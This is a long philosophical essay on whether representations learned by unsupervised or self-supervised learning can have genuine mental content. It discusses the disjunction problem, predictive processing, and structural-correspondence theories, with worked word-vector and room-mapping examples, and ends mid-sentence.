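# Unsupervised learning and mental content: can representations learned without labels have meaning?

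## What it means to ask whether unlabelled learning produces content

Unsupervised learning is learning from data without labels, which are targets supplied from outside the data that tell the learner what each input is. A system that learns this way develops internal states that track things in the world. For example, part of an artificial network trained on enough photographs may come to respond to horses. Philosophers of mind ask whether this makes the network's state *about* horses, in the way that a belief is about something and can be wrong. Korbak (2019), in *Unsupervised learning and the natural origins of content*, argues that unlabelled learning can produce such content. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, whom he argues against, hold that content arises only with social and linguistic practices. Other critics think it requires action, or correction by consequences.

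### Learning with and without labels

Suppose an engineer has a million photographs and wants a program that recognises animals. In supervised learning, people first label each photograph with a word, such as "horse" or "cow", and the program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels. In reinforcement learning, the program instead acts and receives a reward when the result is good. Graves and Clancy (2019) point out in *Unsupervised learning* that both methods need a training signal that a human designs and passes to the computer. An unsupervised learner gets no such signal, only the photographs, and has to find whatever regularities they contain, for instance by grouping similar pictures or by compressing them.

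The version that matters most for the philosophical dispute is self-supervised learning, in which the training procedure hides part of each input and the learner predicts it from the rest. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, list two such tasks among those behind today's large models: next-token prediction, where a language model predicts the next word or word fragment, and masked-patch prediction, where an image model fills in covered squares of a picture. Next-item prediction works for pictures too. Cut a photograph into patches and read them in a fixed order, row by row, as x₁, x₂, …, x_T. A predictor with adjustable settings θ learns by making the following quantity, its loss, as small as it can over all the photographs:

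L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here p is the probability that the predictor gave to the actual next patch, based on the earlier patches. A probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training to reduce the loss therefore tends to move the settings towards values that give the actual next patches in the photographs a higher probability.

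A supervised classifier has a loss of almost the same form, −log p(y | x ; θ), in which x is the whole photograph and y is the word that somebody attached to it. In the predictor xₜ sits where y sat, and xₜ is a piece of the photograph itself. Nobody had to know what a horse is in order to supply it. (People did choose where to point the cameras, and the data carry traces of that choice, but a trace of human interest is not a target.)

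The idea is older than deep learning. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, asked what use a brain can make of the many sensory messages that arrive with neither reward nor punishment. He answered that their redundancy, the regular ways in which they repeat, supplies the knowledge for an internal model of what usually happens. The brain can then check each new message against this model and notice the unusual ones.

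### Vehicle, content and covariance

Suppose a network is trained on unlabelled photographs, and one of its units becomes more active whenever a photograph shows a horse. It also responds to cows in fog. Is its response to the cows an error, or does the unit mean "horse or cow in fog"?

The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that does the representing, in this case the unit's activity. The *content* is what the vehicle represents, and it fixes the conditions under which the vehicle is accurate. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) starts from the observation that sentences and thoughts are physical particulars, such as ink marks or brain events, that come with a condition attached, and that whether the condition obtains matters to explanation. If the unit's content is *horse*, its activity is accurate when the photograph shows a horse and inaccurate when it shows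 the cow in fog. If the content is *horse or cow in fog*, it is accurate both times. Whether the response to the cow is an error therefore depends on the unit's content, even though the vehicle and the photographs are the same in either case.

Covariance, the third notion, is a reliable statistical relation between an internal state and something else, and it carries no implication of accuracy or error. Scientists often mean no more than this by "representation". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a common usage in machine learning, in which a state represents anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. They defend this usage for its purposes because it lets engineers compare encodings without first settling a philosophical argument. But it doesn't account for error. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip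 the visual image will reach left for a cup on her right, although her visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Nor does it determine which of several things a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright strip beside a dark one covaries with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, so on this usage it represents all three.

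Fodor (1984), discussing error in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, wrote that correlations can be more or less reliable, but there is no such thing as a miscorrelation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives an example. If Colleen's spots mean measles in the way that smoke means fire, then she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether or not she has them.

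*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) describes the internal states of trained networks as "statistical encodings" that compress the regularities in their data. Wu treats these as richer than mere covariance, such as that between tree rings and a tree's age, but short of the states that most theories of mind try to explain. For Wu, those states must be able to misrepresent, and the failure must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not merely to an observer. This is a demanding requirement. Fodor is willing to say that a thermometer with a faulty tube misrepresents the temperature, although nothing inside the thermometer registers the fault. The disjunction problem already arises in explaining how a state can be wrong, whether or not the system can register the error.

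Content is also much less than understanding or consciousness, and the dispute over unlabelled learning is only about content. If the unit means *horse*, its activity can be right or wrong about horses, but the network need not know that horses eat grass or have any experience at all. Proponents of phenomenal intentionality, however, tie content to conscious experience and would object to separating the two.

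### The disjunction problem

Say that over some test collection the unit fires a hundred times, ninety-five times for horses and five for cows in fog. We would naturally describe this as ninety-five hits and five mistakes. Suppose, though, that a state means whatever it covaries with. When the unit fires, the probability that the picture shows a horse is 0.95, and the probability that it shows a horse or a cow in fog is 1. "Horse or cow in fog" covaries better with the firing, so on this theory it is the unit's content, and the five mistakes count as hits.

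This is the disjunction problem, whose best-known form comes from Fodor's paper. The same move can explain away any alleged error, because whatever caused the error can be added to the content. In *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, the philosopher Robert Cummins writes, "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content."

The problem is, if anything, worse for an artificial network. The unit's activity is a fixed function of the pixels, so it correlates perfectly with a certain set of pixel patterns, more tightly than with any animal. Shea makes the general point with a state that roughly tracks predators but more closely tracks a pattern of shadow on the retina. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, our unit represents pixel patterns and is never wrong. Some stray causes also don't look like errors. The unit might fire at an empty saddle,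 much as the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" makes people think of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* use the Fido case to show that the disjunction problem can arise without anyone having a false belief. A theory still has to explain why the unit's meaning doesn't include saddles.

It must also do so without presupposing meaning. Fodor asks for a statement of the form "R represents S if and only if C", in which C contains no word like "means", "refers" or "intends". We assume the answer if we say that the unit means *horse* because it is the network's horse-detector and misfires on cows. Most of the discussion has focused on three ways round the problem.

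Fred Dretske proposed that the training period fixes a unit's content. The unit means whatever it correlates with during training, and its response to anything else later is a mistake. Fodor objected that there is no principled moment at which learning stops. This objection is weaker against a network, whose engineers do stop the training on a particular day. His main objection is harder to answer. If a cow in fog had turned up during training, it would have activated the unit then too, so training established a correlation with a disjunction that includes cows in fog. Dretske could answer that a teacher would have corrected the response, but then the content depends on the teacher's intentions, which are among the things a theory of content is supposed to explain.

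Unlabelled photographs come without a teacher's answers, but the loss still penalises some errors. If the unit's activity leads the network to predict a mane where the photograph has horns, the loss goes up, and training may adjust the settings so that the network tells the two animals apart. Yet the loss compares a predicted patch with an actual patch. It is not obvious that being wrong about the next patch amounts to being wrong about an animal, and much of the argument over unlabelled learning is about whether it can.

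A second proposal is that only causes operating in normal viewing conditions count, which excludes fog. This doesn't explain why the unit doesn't mean *horse in good light*, or why a unit that means *horse* in good light should still mean *horse* in fog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces both objections to Fodor, who also doubted that "normal" has a settled sense where nothing has a purpose. A thermometer is for measuring air temperature, so we can tell what counts as a bad reading. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both air temperature and body heat, but the coin isn't for measuring either, so we can't say which it gets wrong. Theories that ground content in function start from this point, taking a state's function to be what its history of selection or training set it up to do.

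Fodor's own later proposal was asymmetric dependence. Cows in fog set the unit off only because they look like horses, so if horses stopped setting it off, cows would too. Horses would still set it off if cows no longer did, for example because the system had learned to see through fog. The cow link therefore depends on the horse link but not the reverse, and on this proposal that is why the unit means *horse*. The proposal explains this without mentioning meanings.

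Cummins was not persuaded, and his argument, which he makes with mice and shrews, also applies here. Each link can be broken in two ways. If horse-like looks no longer set off the unit, both links fail. If one of the animals no longer looks horse-like, only that animal's link fails. The asymmetry appears only if one breaks the horse link in the first way and the cow link in the second. Cummins concedes that he has no decisive reply to someone who simply stipulates this, but he objects that so contrived a condition no longer explains why the unit means what it does. Shea similarly suspects that the cow link may depend on the horse link *because* the unit means *horse*.

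None of these solutions is generally accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and a recurring problem is that they reintroduce semantic notions. Wu extends this charge to teleosemantics, predictive processing and enactivism, arguing that each at some step uses concepts that apply only to a system that can already represent. Wu diagnoses the problem but offers no replacement theory, so the charge does not show that explaining content without semantic notions is impossible. It is, however, a reason to examine closely the first step of any account, including those that appeal to unlabelled learning.

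### "Structure alone" and "interaction"

The claim that learned structure is enough for content has two readings. "Structure" can mean the statistics of the input, such as which patches tend to follow which or how often manes come with hooves, which is Barlow's redundancy. Or it can mean the relations among the learner's internal states. For example, the state that horses produce is close to the one for cows and far from the one for teapots. Two networks of different design can learn from the same photographs and arrange their states differently. Researchers who compare networks often ignore the individual units and check only whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. Landau and Keren object that such agreement does nothing to solve the disjunction problem. Two networks might agree perfectly and still both put foggy cows next to horses. Whether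 a mapping from internal relations to relations in the world could do better is a separate question.

"Interaction" is an even looser term. It can mean causal contact through the senses, as when light from a horse reaches a lens, or it can mean bodily action. It can also mean correction by consequences, where the results of what a system does change or eliminate its states, or shared social practice, in which others hold a speaker to common standards for using a sign.

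A system can have causal contact, action, correction or social practice without having all four. A next-patch predictor fed by a fixed camera has causal contact with the world but does not act. A robot that drives around a field with its settings frozen acts, but the consequences never correct it. A program that learns a board game by playing itself is corrected by winning and losing, though it has no body. A solitary predator has contact, action and correction without conventions. Social practice is hard to have on its own, because taking part requires some contact with the other participants and some way of acting on them, though typed messages might provide both.

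The absence of labels settles little of this. *Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Graves and Ranzato, 2018) sorts kinds of learning by two independent questions, whether there is a teacher and whether the learner is active. Curiosity-driven exploration is active learning without a teacher. So someone could hold that unlabelled learning is enough for content if the learner also explores, while denying that structure alone is enough. The appeal to input statistics is also compatible with contact, since the photographs have the statistics they have because light from real animals reached real cameras. The appeal to internal relations is more radical. On that view, contact may have shaped the states, but their content depends only on the pattern of relations, so a system with the same pattern and a quite different past would have the same content.

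Contact alone does not distinguish the foggy cow from the horse, since both reach the camera by the same route. Adding a body may not help either. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for what they call referential grounding, the tie between an internal state and the thing it refers to. A robot that rolls towards whatever excites the unit will roll towards the foggy cow as readily as the horse, so its wheels can affect what the unit means only through what happens when it arrives.

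## The argument that prediction without labels is enough

Defenders of unlabelled learning argue that a learner can pick up grammar by trying to predict the next word of a sentence, even though nobody labels the nouns and verbs for it. Predicting well requires some grammar, so a learner with none may seem unable to start. But it can begin with bad guesses, compare each one with the word that actually comes next, and adjust. Over enough sentences it learns a good deal of grammar this way, which makes its later guesses better.

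The philosopher Andy Clark applies this argument to the mind in *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016). He defends predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input and correcting the errors. He calls the prediction task "a kind of bootstrap heaven", after the image of people pulling themselves up by their own bootstraps. If predictive processing is right, a young brain is in much the same position as the learner without grammar.

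### How a learner could start with nothing

The argument has four steps:

1. Predicting an input well takes knowledge of the regularities behind it, such as the grammar behind a sentence or the solid objects behind a changing image.
2. A learner that keeps predicting, and adjusts itself after each miss, gains this knowledge.
3. The next piece of input reveals the size of each miss, so the learner needs no teacher.
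4. A learner can therefore start with none of this knowledge and end with a lot of it.

Large language models have made it hard to deny that prediction without labels is enough for knowledge, if "knowledge" just means settings that improve prediction. But content also requires that the learner's states represent the regularities in the data and can be wrong about them. Most of the dispute is about this requirement.

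In a blog post introducing his book, Clark describes how a brain might carry out the first four. In this account, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, down to the incoming signals from the senses. When the actual activity differs from the prediction, an error signal travels up, weighted by an estimate of its reliability, and the higher level revises its prediction. Low levels come to specialise in lines and edges, and higher levels in things made of them, up to the course of play in a hockey game. The same system can also run without input, producing the activity it would predict for an imagined scene.

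Jakob Hohwy makes a similar argument about perception in *The Predictive Mind* (2013). A brain receives only the effects that outside things have on the senses, so it can't compare its guess about a cause with the cause itself. Hohwy wants a theory to explain, within this limit, how the brain interprets its input and where it got the prior beliefs that guide the interpretation. Both must also count as good or bad inferences, not just as things the brain happens to do. He thinks a bootstrapping process can meet all these requirements at once.

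Barlow had already given a reason to think that unlabelled learning must come first. He argued that knowledge of what usually happens is a prerequisite for ordinary learning, which would include learning that a certain sound goes with food. He thought some of this knowledge requires only the averages, variances and covariances of the sensory messages.

### A worked example with "tea" and "coffee"

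Word vectors show on a small scale how much a learner can get from unlabelled text. Suppose we go through a collection of text and count how often each of four words occurs near each of three context words. With imaginary counts, the result might be:

| | cup | sugar | nail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 24 | 14 | 2 | 40 |
| coffee | 44 | 32 | 4 | 80 |
| spoon | 18 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| hammer | 4 | 4 | 72 | 80 |
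| Total | 90 | 70 | 80 | 240 |

"Tea" occurs near "cup" in 24 of the 240 pairings, so the probability of the pair, p(w,c), is 0.1. The probability of "tea" is 40/240, or about 0.167, and the probability of "cup" is 90/240, or 0.375. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, we would expect the pair with a probability of 0.167 × 0.375, which is 0.0625. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the actual probability divided by the expected one:

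PMI(w,c) = log [ p(w,c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

For "tea" and "cup" this is log(0.1/0.0625) = log 1.6, or 0.47 in natural logarithms. A positive value means that the words occur together more often than chance would predict, and a negative value means less often. If we do the same for every cell, each word gets a row of three numbers, which is its vector:

| | cup | sugar | nail |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.47 | 0.18 | −1.90 |
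| coffee | 0.38 | 0.32 | −1.90 |
| spoon | 0.18 | 0.54 | −1.90 |
| hammer | −2.01 | −1.76 | 0.99 |

A standard way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For "tea" and "coffee" it is 0.997, and for "tea" and "hammer" it is −0.56. "Coffee" is twice as common as "tea" in this text, but dividing by p(w) removes the difference. The word "drink" doesn't appear in the table, and no label marks tea and coffee as the same kind of thing.

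This counting is closely connected with prediction. PMI can be written as log p(c|w) − log p(c). Someone guessing the context word with no other information gives "cup" a probability of 0.375, for a loss of −log 0.375 = 0.98 when the word is "cup". Someone who knows that the neighbouring word is "tea" gives it a probability of 24/40, or 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. The difference, 0.47, is the PMI. So each number in a word's vector is the amount by which knowing that word reduces the loss on one context word. *What can language models tell us about human cognition* (Connell and Lynott, 2024) separates count-vector models, which accumulate co-occurrences much as we have done, from predict models, which train a neural network to predict a word from its context or the reverse. Both kinds measure the similarity of two words by the geometry of their vectors.

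The cosine of "spoon" with "tea" is 0.97, almost as high as that of "coffee" with "tea", because "spoon" also appears near "cup" and "sugar". The group that we wanted to call *drinks* could therefore equally be *things on a café table*. If we add a fourth context word, "brew", with counts of 18 for "tea", 38 for "coffee" and 2 each for "spoon" and "hammer", the cosine of "tea" and "spoon" falls to 0.60, while that of "tea" and "coffee" stays at 0.997. The new column separates "tea" and "coffee" from "spoon", but the group could now be either *drinks* or *things people brew*, which differ because milk is a drink that nobody brews. This is the disjunction problem again. Extra columns rule out some candidates, but they don't show what would make one of the remaining candidates the content.

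The calculation also doesn't depend on the words themselves, since we could replace "tea" with 17 and "cup" with 502 throughout the text and get the same vectors. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz uses similar facts about large language models to argue against content in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*. Each point in a model's space gets its identity only from its position relative to the others, so Barenholtz concludes that there is "no content at the address". This is too quick as an argument against content, because no vehicle has its content stored inside it. The ink in the printed word "tea" has nothing to do with tea by itself either. But a defender of learned content does have to name the relation that connects the vector to tea.

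### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin say that nobody has found a natural relation that makes a state capable of being accurate or inaccurate, at least in minds without language. They call this the hard problem of content. Covariance doesn't do this, however much of it there is, and a theorist who starts from signals that already carry messages about the world has assumed what she set out to explain.

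Their own view, radical enactivism, is that basic cognition has no content. Piekarski (2017) summarises the view in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*: language and culture impose content on mental processes that didn't have it before. They accept that some thinking has content. A person who says that the kettle has boiled represents the world as being a certain way and may be wrong. But they deny that perception and skilled action in general work like this.

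Applied to our table, the objection is that the vector for "tea" summarises co-occurrences, and a summary isn't yet a claim about anything. A table with a million words would be a better summary, but still not a claim. If a defender answers that the vector carries the information *tea is a drink*, Hutto and Myin will ask what "information" means. If it means covariance, the vector can't be wrong, and if it means a message, we need to know where the message came from.

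### "Bootstrap hell"

Hutto turned this into a direct attack on Clark, arguing that bootstrap heaven is really bootstrap hell once we look realistically at the brain's situation. A brain has to make predictions before it can learn from them, and on Clark's theory predictions represent how things are. A brain without content can't make predictions with content, so it has nothing to learn from.

We can easily miss this difficulty when we describe brains from outside. Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong showed volunteers striped patterns at one of eight orientations and worked out from scans of the visual cortex which orientation a volunteer was viewing. Their decoding program had learned from scans labeled with the correct orientation, but the rest of the volunteer's brain has the activity without the labels. The program's success therefore doesn't show by itself that the cortex contains the message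 "tilted 45 degrees".

A defender of unlabelled learning has a good answer to part of this circularity objection. The next-patch predictor in the previous section can start with random settings, and its training doesn't require the early probabilities to be about horses or anything else. Clark similarly says, in the discussion below his blog post, that comparing a prediction with the actual activity is an automatic physical operation that doesn't require any part of the brain to understand the signals. The account is therefore circular only if the first predictions must already have content, and learning can evidently start without it.

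Hutto can accept this, though, because he doesn't deny that brains learn. He distinguishes predictions with content, which people make, from embodied expectations without content, which brains have. On this view, the settings of a trained brain are something like biases left by its history. Hohwy rejects the idea of "mere biases" because he takes inference to have norms for what we *should* conclude from our evidence. But Hutto disputes whether the brain's processes are subject to such norms, so an argument against him can't assume that they are.

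Given this, the objection seems to me weaker than its name suggests. It doesn't show that an unlabelled learner can never acquire content, but the defender still has to explain what changes between the random settings at the start and the trained settings at the end that gives the later states accuracy conditions. The change might be gradual, just as a child becomes an adult without doing so on any particular day. But we know roughly what being an adult consists in, while what having content consists in is still disputed.

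In the same discussion, Inman Harvey, who works on evolutionary robotics, pressed Clark on how anyone could test whether part of a mechanism is predicting, given only a wiring diagram with every label that hints at a function removed. The mechanism might be a drinks machine, a thermostat, a worm's nervous system, or a sunflower that turns overnight to where the sun will rise. Clark replied that whether a signal is a prediction depends on its role in the whole system, and that engineers at a nuclear power plant describe signals this way without imagining a little person who reads them. Harvey was not satisfied, because he thought one could make up such a story for any mechanism.

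Clark then conceded that predictions must ultimately have contents, because otherwise all we have is complicated dynamics. In a reply to the philosopher Dan Ryder, who had suggested grounding the contents in function, he said that a signal's role can establish its content "assuming some kind of niche or adaptive backdrop". His example was Rao and Ballard's network model of early vision, which he said would already be making predictions with real content if it ran in a creature that needs to see to survive. Clark leaves the details to others, but in his example the content depends partly on the creature's needs. So the best-known advocate of bootstrap heaven doesn't hold that prediction is enough by itself.

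Piekarski defends predictive processing against Hutto more directly. He argues that Hutto misreads Clark's distinction between conscious guessing and the automatic guessing in neural processing as a boundary between states with content and states without. According to predictive processing, however, conscious and automatic predictions belong to one model with many levels. The content of predictions at higher levels affects those at lower levels, so there is no natural place to put such a boundary.

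This is a fair objection to Hutto's division, but it doesn't explain where content comes from. The lower levels could inherit content from the higher ones only if the higher ones had some. Piekarski concedes that satisfaction conditions (conditions under which a representation succeeds) aren't enough to solve the hard problem. To fill the gap, he draws on Paul Cisek's theory of decision-making, in which representations of possible actions compete in the brain until one is selected. He also cites Marcin Miłkowski, who holds that content makes a causal difference because it allows a system to correct mistaken predictions. Both additions go beyond the claim that learning to predict is enough.

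### Korbak's reply

Korbak uses neural language models to illustrate his claim that unlabelled learning can produce content. He also argues that Hutto and Myin's own account of content needs an equivalent bootstrapping. His claim about content is stronger than his defence of predictive processing requires, since he only needs to show that the bootstrap-hell argument fails. Korbak claimed only this in the abstract of his April 2019 draft, and added in the version that appeared in September that unlabelled learning does produce content.

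The research he cites shows what unlabelled training on text could do by then, though today's models do all of it far better. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues had trained word vectors for which subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a result closest to "Paris". Matthew Peters and colleagues gave a word a different vector in each sentence, so "bank" has one vector when it means the side of a river and another when it means a lender. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word of web pages and found that it could attempt translation and summarising without training on labelled examples of either.

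This is a convincing reply to the charge that a learner can't get started. These networks began with random settings and learned a great deal of usable structure from unlabelled data. Such learning therefore doesn't require prior knowledge of grammar or of the world.

It is less clear as evidence of content, partly because of the training data. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, report that critics fault language models for their training objective, the format of their internal representations, and the type of data they train on. The data is a particular problem for an argument against Hutto and Myin, because a language model learns from sentences that people wrote while taking part in the practices that Hutto and Myin regard as the source of content. If the vector for "tea" does mean *tea*, they can say that it derives that meaning from English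 speakers. Korbak's defender could reply that the model only receives strings of text and never joins in the practices, but the argument would then depend on what counts as taking part. A network trained on raw photographs or sound would be a cleaner test, and closer to the case of an infant's brain, which has to start learning without reading anything.

The other difficulty would remain even with photographs. There are two ways to explain why the vector for "tea" predicts its neighbours so well. The first is that people put tea in cups, and therefore write about cups of tea. On this explanation, the vector is useful because it tracks a fact about the world, which looks like a reason to say that it represents that fact. The second is that "tea" often occurs near "cup" in the training text, and the test text is similar. Both explanations are true, and the second is enough to account for the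 drop in the loss.

In a world where tea has never existed, a machine could produce random strings with the same co-occurrence probabilities as English. A learner trained on its output would end up with the same vectors as one trained on English. If we say that only the learner trained on English represents tea, we are relying on where the text came from, and learned structure is not enough on its own. If we say that both represent tea, we need to explain how a learner can represent something that neither it nor its data has ever had any connection to. A defender can take either position. The success of language models doesn't show which is right, since both learners would predict equally well.

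Korbak's examples show that useful structure can arise without labels or prior knowledge. To support the claim that content also arises this way, they must be combined with a theory of what gives that structure its accuracy conditions.

### Dennett's "loan of intelligence"

Daniel Dennett raised a related worry about theories on which the brain sends and receives messages. He wrote that a theorist who calls a brain event a signal or a message "takes out a loan of intelligence", because a message is useless without something that can read it. Until the theorist explains that reader, he has only postponed explaining intelligence.

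In *Debt-free intelligence*, Davies-Barton, Raja and colleagues work out what neuroscientists take for granted when they describe perception with Claude Shannon's theory of information. For Shannon, the information in a message i is log₂ [1/P(i)], where P(i) is the probability the receiver gave it beforehand. In our table, "cup" carries about 1.4 bits for a receiver who knows only how common it is, and about 0.7 bits for one who has just seen "tea". Meaning doesn't affect the amount, so a profound message and a nonsensical one carry equal information if they were equally likely. But the receiver needs a list of the possible messages, with their probabilities, and a code for reading them.

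Davies-Barton and colleagues argue that if perception is decoding, the brain must already know four things: which properties of outside things its stimuli can stand for, how likely each property is, which stimuli go with which properties, and the code that connects them. The code includes, for instance, how the reflectance of a surface turns into brightness on the retina. All of this is knowledge of the environment, which the brain could acquire only by perceiving. But on this theory, perceiving already requires that knowledge.

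Unsupervised learning seems to offer a way to explain how representations get their meaning without assuming that meaning from the start. The test case in their paper is the autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input. An encoder turns the input x into a smaller set of numbers, ĥ, and a decoder uses ĥ to produce a copy, x̂. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂. Because ĥ is smaller than x, the network can't pass everything through and has to find regularities that let it compress the input. By the end of training, the encoder and decoder share a code that neither had at the start.

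The network does start with assumptions from its designers, typically that small changes in the input should make small changes in ĥ, or that the causes behind the data are few, independent of one another, or slow to change. Davies-Barton and colleagues think it would be a mistake to call these assumptions further loans, because the designers know them, but the network never uses them as beliefs. They compare the network to the larva of a water beetle, which has an eye spot and a circuit that makes it respond to light. Light comes from above and the larva's prey floats on the surface, so the circuit helps it feed without its having to believe that light comes from above.

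The autoencoder still leaves a gap in the explanation, because its input x and output x̂ are both pictures. Two of the four assumptions that needed explaining were about the link between stimuli and things in the outside world. The network would explain that link only if its code ĥ matched h, the set of causes that produced the pictures. Researchers commonly interpret ĥ this way, but the loss compares only x̂ with x. A network could therefore copy pictures very well using numbers that correspond to no object or property in the scene.

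Davies-Barton and colleagues conclude that autoencoders aren't communication systems in Shannon's sense, so explaining them doesn't require assuming that they contain meaningful messages. They think the same of brains. They follow the psychologist James Gibson in holding that the environment already contains structure that specifies what is there, such as the rate at which the image of an approaching object expands. A brain or a network adjusts itself to this structure, and with enough examples it can handle a new case by fitting it in among old ones, without modelling what lies behind them. So someone can be impressed by unlabelled learning and still see no need to speak of content.

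But it doesn't rule out content. Dennett's loan objection applies when a theory needs something in the brain to read the signals. Clark's power-plant engineers describe a signal as carrying an error because of what it does in the control system, and no component has to read it.

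## Content as position in a learned structure

The word vector for "tea" is close to the vector for "coffee" and far from the one for "hammer". Tea, the drink, is also more like coffee than like a hammer. Many philosophers think a match of this kind could be what connects a learned state to the thing it represents. The state doesn't have to look like the thing. A dot on a railway map looks nothing like a station, but its position relative to the other dots matches the station's position relative to the other stations.

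The idea suits unlabelled learning, which extracts relations and little else. It is also popular. Artiga (2026) lists ten versions of the view that using such a match is part of what makes a mechanism a clear case of representation. Artiga separates this view from the question that matters for content, which is whether the match also determines what the representation is about.

### Structural correspondence

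Take a set V of vehicles and a relation R that holds between some pairs of them. Take also a set W of things in the world and a relation S that holds between some pairs of those. Let f be a rule that pairs each vehicle with exactly one thing, leaving nothing out on either side. Then f is a structural correspondence if, for every x and y in V,

x R y if and only if f(x) S f(y)

The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gives the example of a diagram with a dot for each person in a group and a line joining two dots whenever the two people know each other. Here R is "joined by a line" and S is "acquainted with". The two relations share only the pattern of pairs they hold between, which is all the definition requires.

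Mathematicians call this strict version an isomorphism, but looser versions are often more realistic. A photograph reduces three dimensions to two, so many points in a scene share one point in the picture, but it still preserves which things lie between which others. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, counts such projections as isomorphisms in a broad sense. The strict version is easier to use for counting, and the main objections to it also apply to the looser ones.

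The strongest claim for structure is that a vehicle v represents a thing w whenever some structural correspondence maps v to w. If so, the learner trained on a machine's random strings would have states with the same content as those of the learner trained on English. Williams (2025) says in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that theorists rarely go this far. Even so, the claim can be more useful than one might expect.

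### Six rooms and six tones

Suppose a building has six rooms in a ring, with a door between each room and the next. A different tone plays in each room. A learner wanders around in the dark, hearing the tones, but nobody tells it where it is. After a while it has learned which tones can follow each other. Tone A, for example, comes just before or after B and F, but never next to C, D or E. The learner's states for the tones now stand in the relation "can follow", and the rooms stand in the relation "has a door to".

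There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to assign the six tones to the six rooms. Most of them put at least one pair of neighboring tones, such as A and B, in rooms with no door between them. In an assignment that preserves adjacency, A can go in any of the six rooms, B must go in one of the two rooms next door, and every other tone then has only one place left. This gives 6 × 2 = 12 assignments, which are the six rotations of the ring and their mirror images. Adjacency alone therefore doesn't determine which of the six rooms A represents.

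Next, we add a side room, with its own tone, that opens off one of the ring rooms. One tone now has three neighbours, so it must go in the only room with three doors. We can still flip the ring over, exchanging clockwise and anticlockwise, which leaves 2 assignments. Finally, we add a corridor of two rooms, one behind the other, to a ring room next to the one with the side room. Two rooms now have three doors, but one leads to a dead end one room deep and the other to a dead end two rooms deep. Only 1 assignment is left, because flipping the ring would put the long dead end where the short one should be.

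| Building | Rooms | Possible assignments | Assignments that preserve adjacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 6 | 720 | 12 |
| Ring with side room | 7 | 5,040 | 2 |
| Ring with side room and corridor | 9 | 362,880 | 1 |

The learner got this result without anyone pairing tones with rooms. It didn't need to walk through the rooms either, since a recording of the tones in the same order would have taught it the same relations. An irregular structure eliminates the rival assignments that a regular one leaves open, and most real environments are much less regular than a ring of rooms. This seems to be the best argument that position alone can determine what a state represents.

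### Maps in brains and networks

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Robert Cummins defends an account close to the strong claim. He holds that a representation's content is whatever shares its structure. Its target is what a system is using the representation for on some occasion, and an error is a mismatch between the two.

Cummins needs this distinction because structure alone doesn't produce errors. Suppose our learner never uses one of the doors in the ring, so its structure has a gap where the building has a door. The same structure would perfectly match another building that had a wall there, so by itself it is as much a correct map of that building as a faulty map of the learner's building. It is a mistake only if the learner's building is the target, and Cummins explains targets by the functions of the mechanisms that use the representation. So even a theory on which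 structure fixes all of the content needs something else to explain how a representation can be wrong.

In *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, O'Brien and Opie (2004) also think that content rests on resemblance between patterns of relations. The relations among vehicles may be physical, or they may be causal, with one vehicle tending to bring about another. A thermostat with a bending metal strip relies on physical relations. The strip curves more as the room gets warmer, so the order of its curvatures matches the order of the temperatures. But that order also matches any other series, such as the heights of people in a queue. O'Brien and Opie therefore add interpretation, which requires a vehicle to change how the system is disposed to behave towards some domain, such as the air in the room. The resemblance then determines which temperature each curvature stands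 for.

Paul Churchland developed a version of this view for neural networks. The activity of each unit in a layer is one axis of a space, so a layer of 100 units has a 100-dimensional space, and each input produces a point in it. Training moves the points until, for instance, pictures of horses fall in one region and pictures of teapots in another. Churchland regards this space as a map of a domain such as faces or colours. A sensory input then acts like a "you are here" marker, and what the marker indicates depends on the whole map.

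Shea's (2003) doctoral thesis at King's College London, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, starts from this idea. Shea develops a theory of content for networks that learn with labels, in which the vehicles are clusters of points in the network's space, not individual units. He then extends the approach to some unsupervised networks, which he considers plausible models of systems in real brains. The approach explains how a network can acquire an entirely new representation, because training can form a cluster where there wasn't one before. But Shea doesn't think a cluster's position settles its content, and he gives a role to the network's inputs and outputs and to the circumstances in which the cluster developed. He accepts that the approach doesn't cover conceptual thought.

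Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy apply structural correspondence to predictive processing. A brain that predicts its input has a generative model, in which variables for hidden causes influence one another and together produce the expected input. Kiefer and Hohwy argue that a variable gets its content from its place in this model, whose structure resembles the causal structure of the world. They also offer a measure of misrepresentation that the brain can use without access to the outside. Let p(z|x) be the probability that the model implies for a cause z after an input x, and let q(z) be the brain's quick estimate of it. The measure is the divergence between them:

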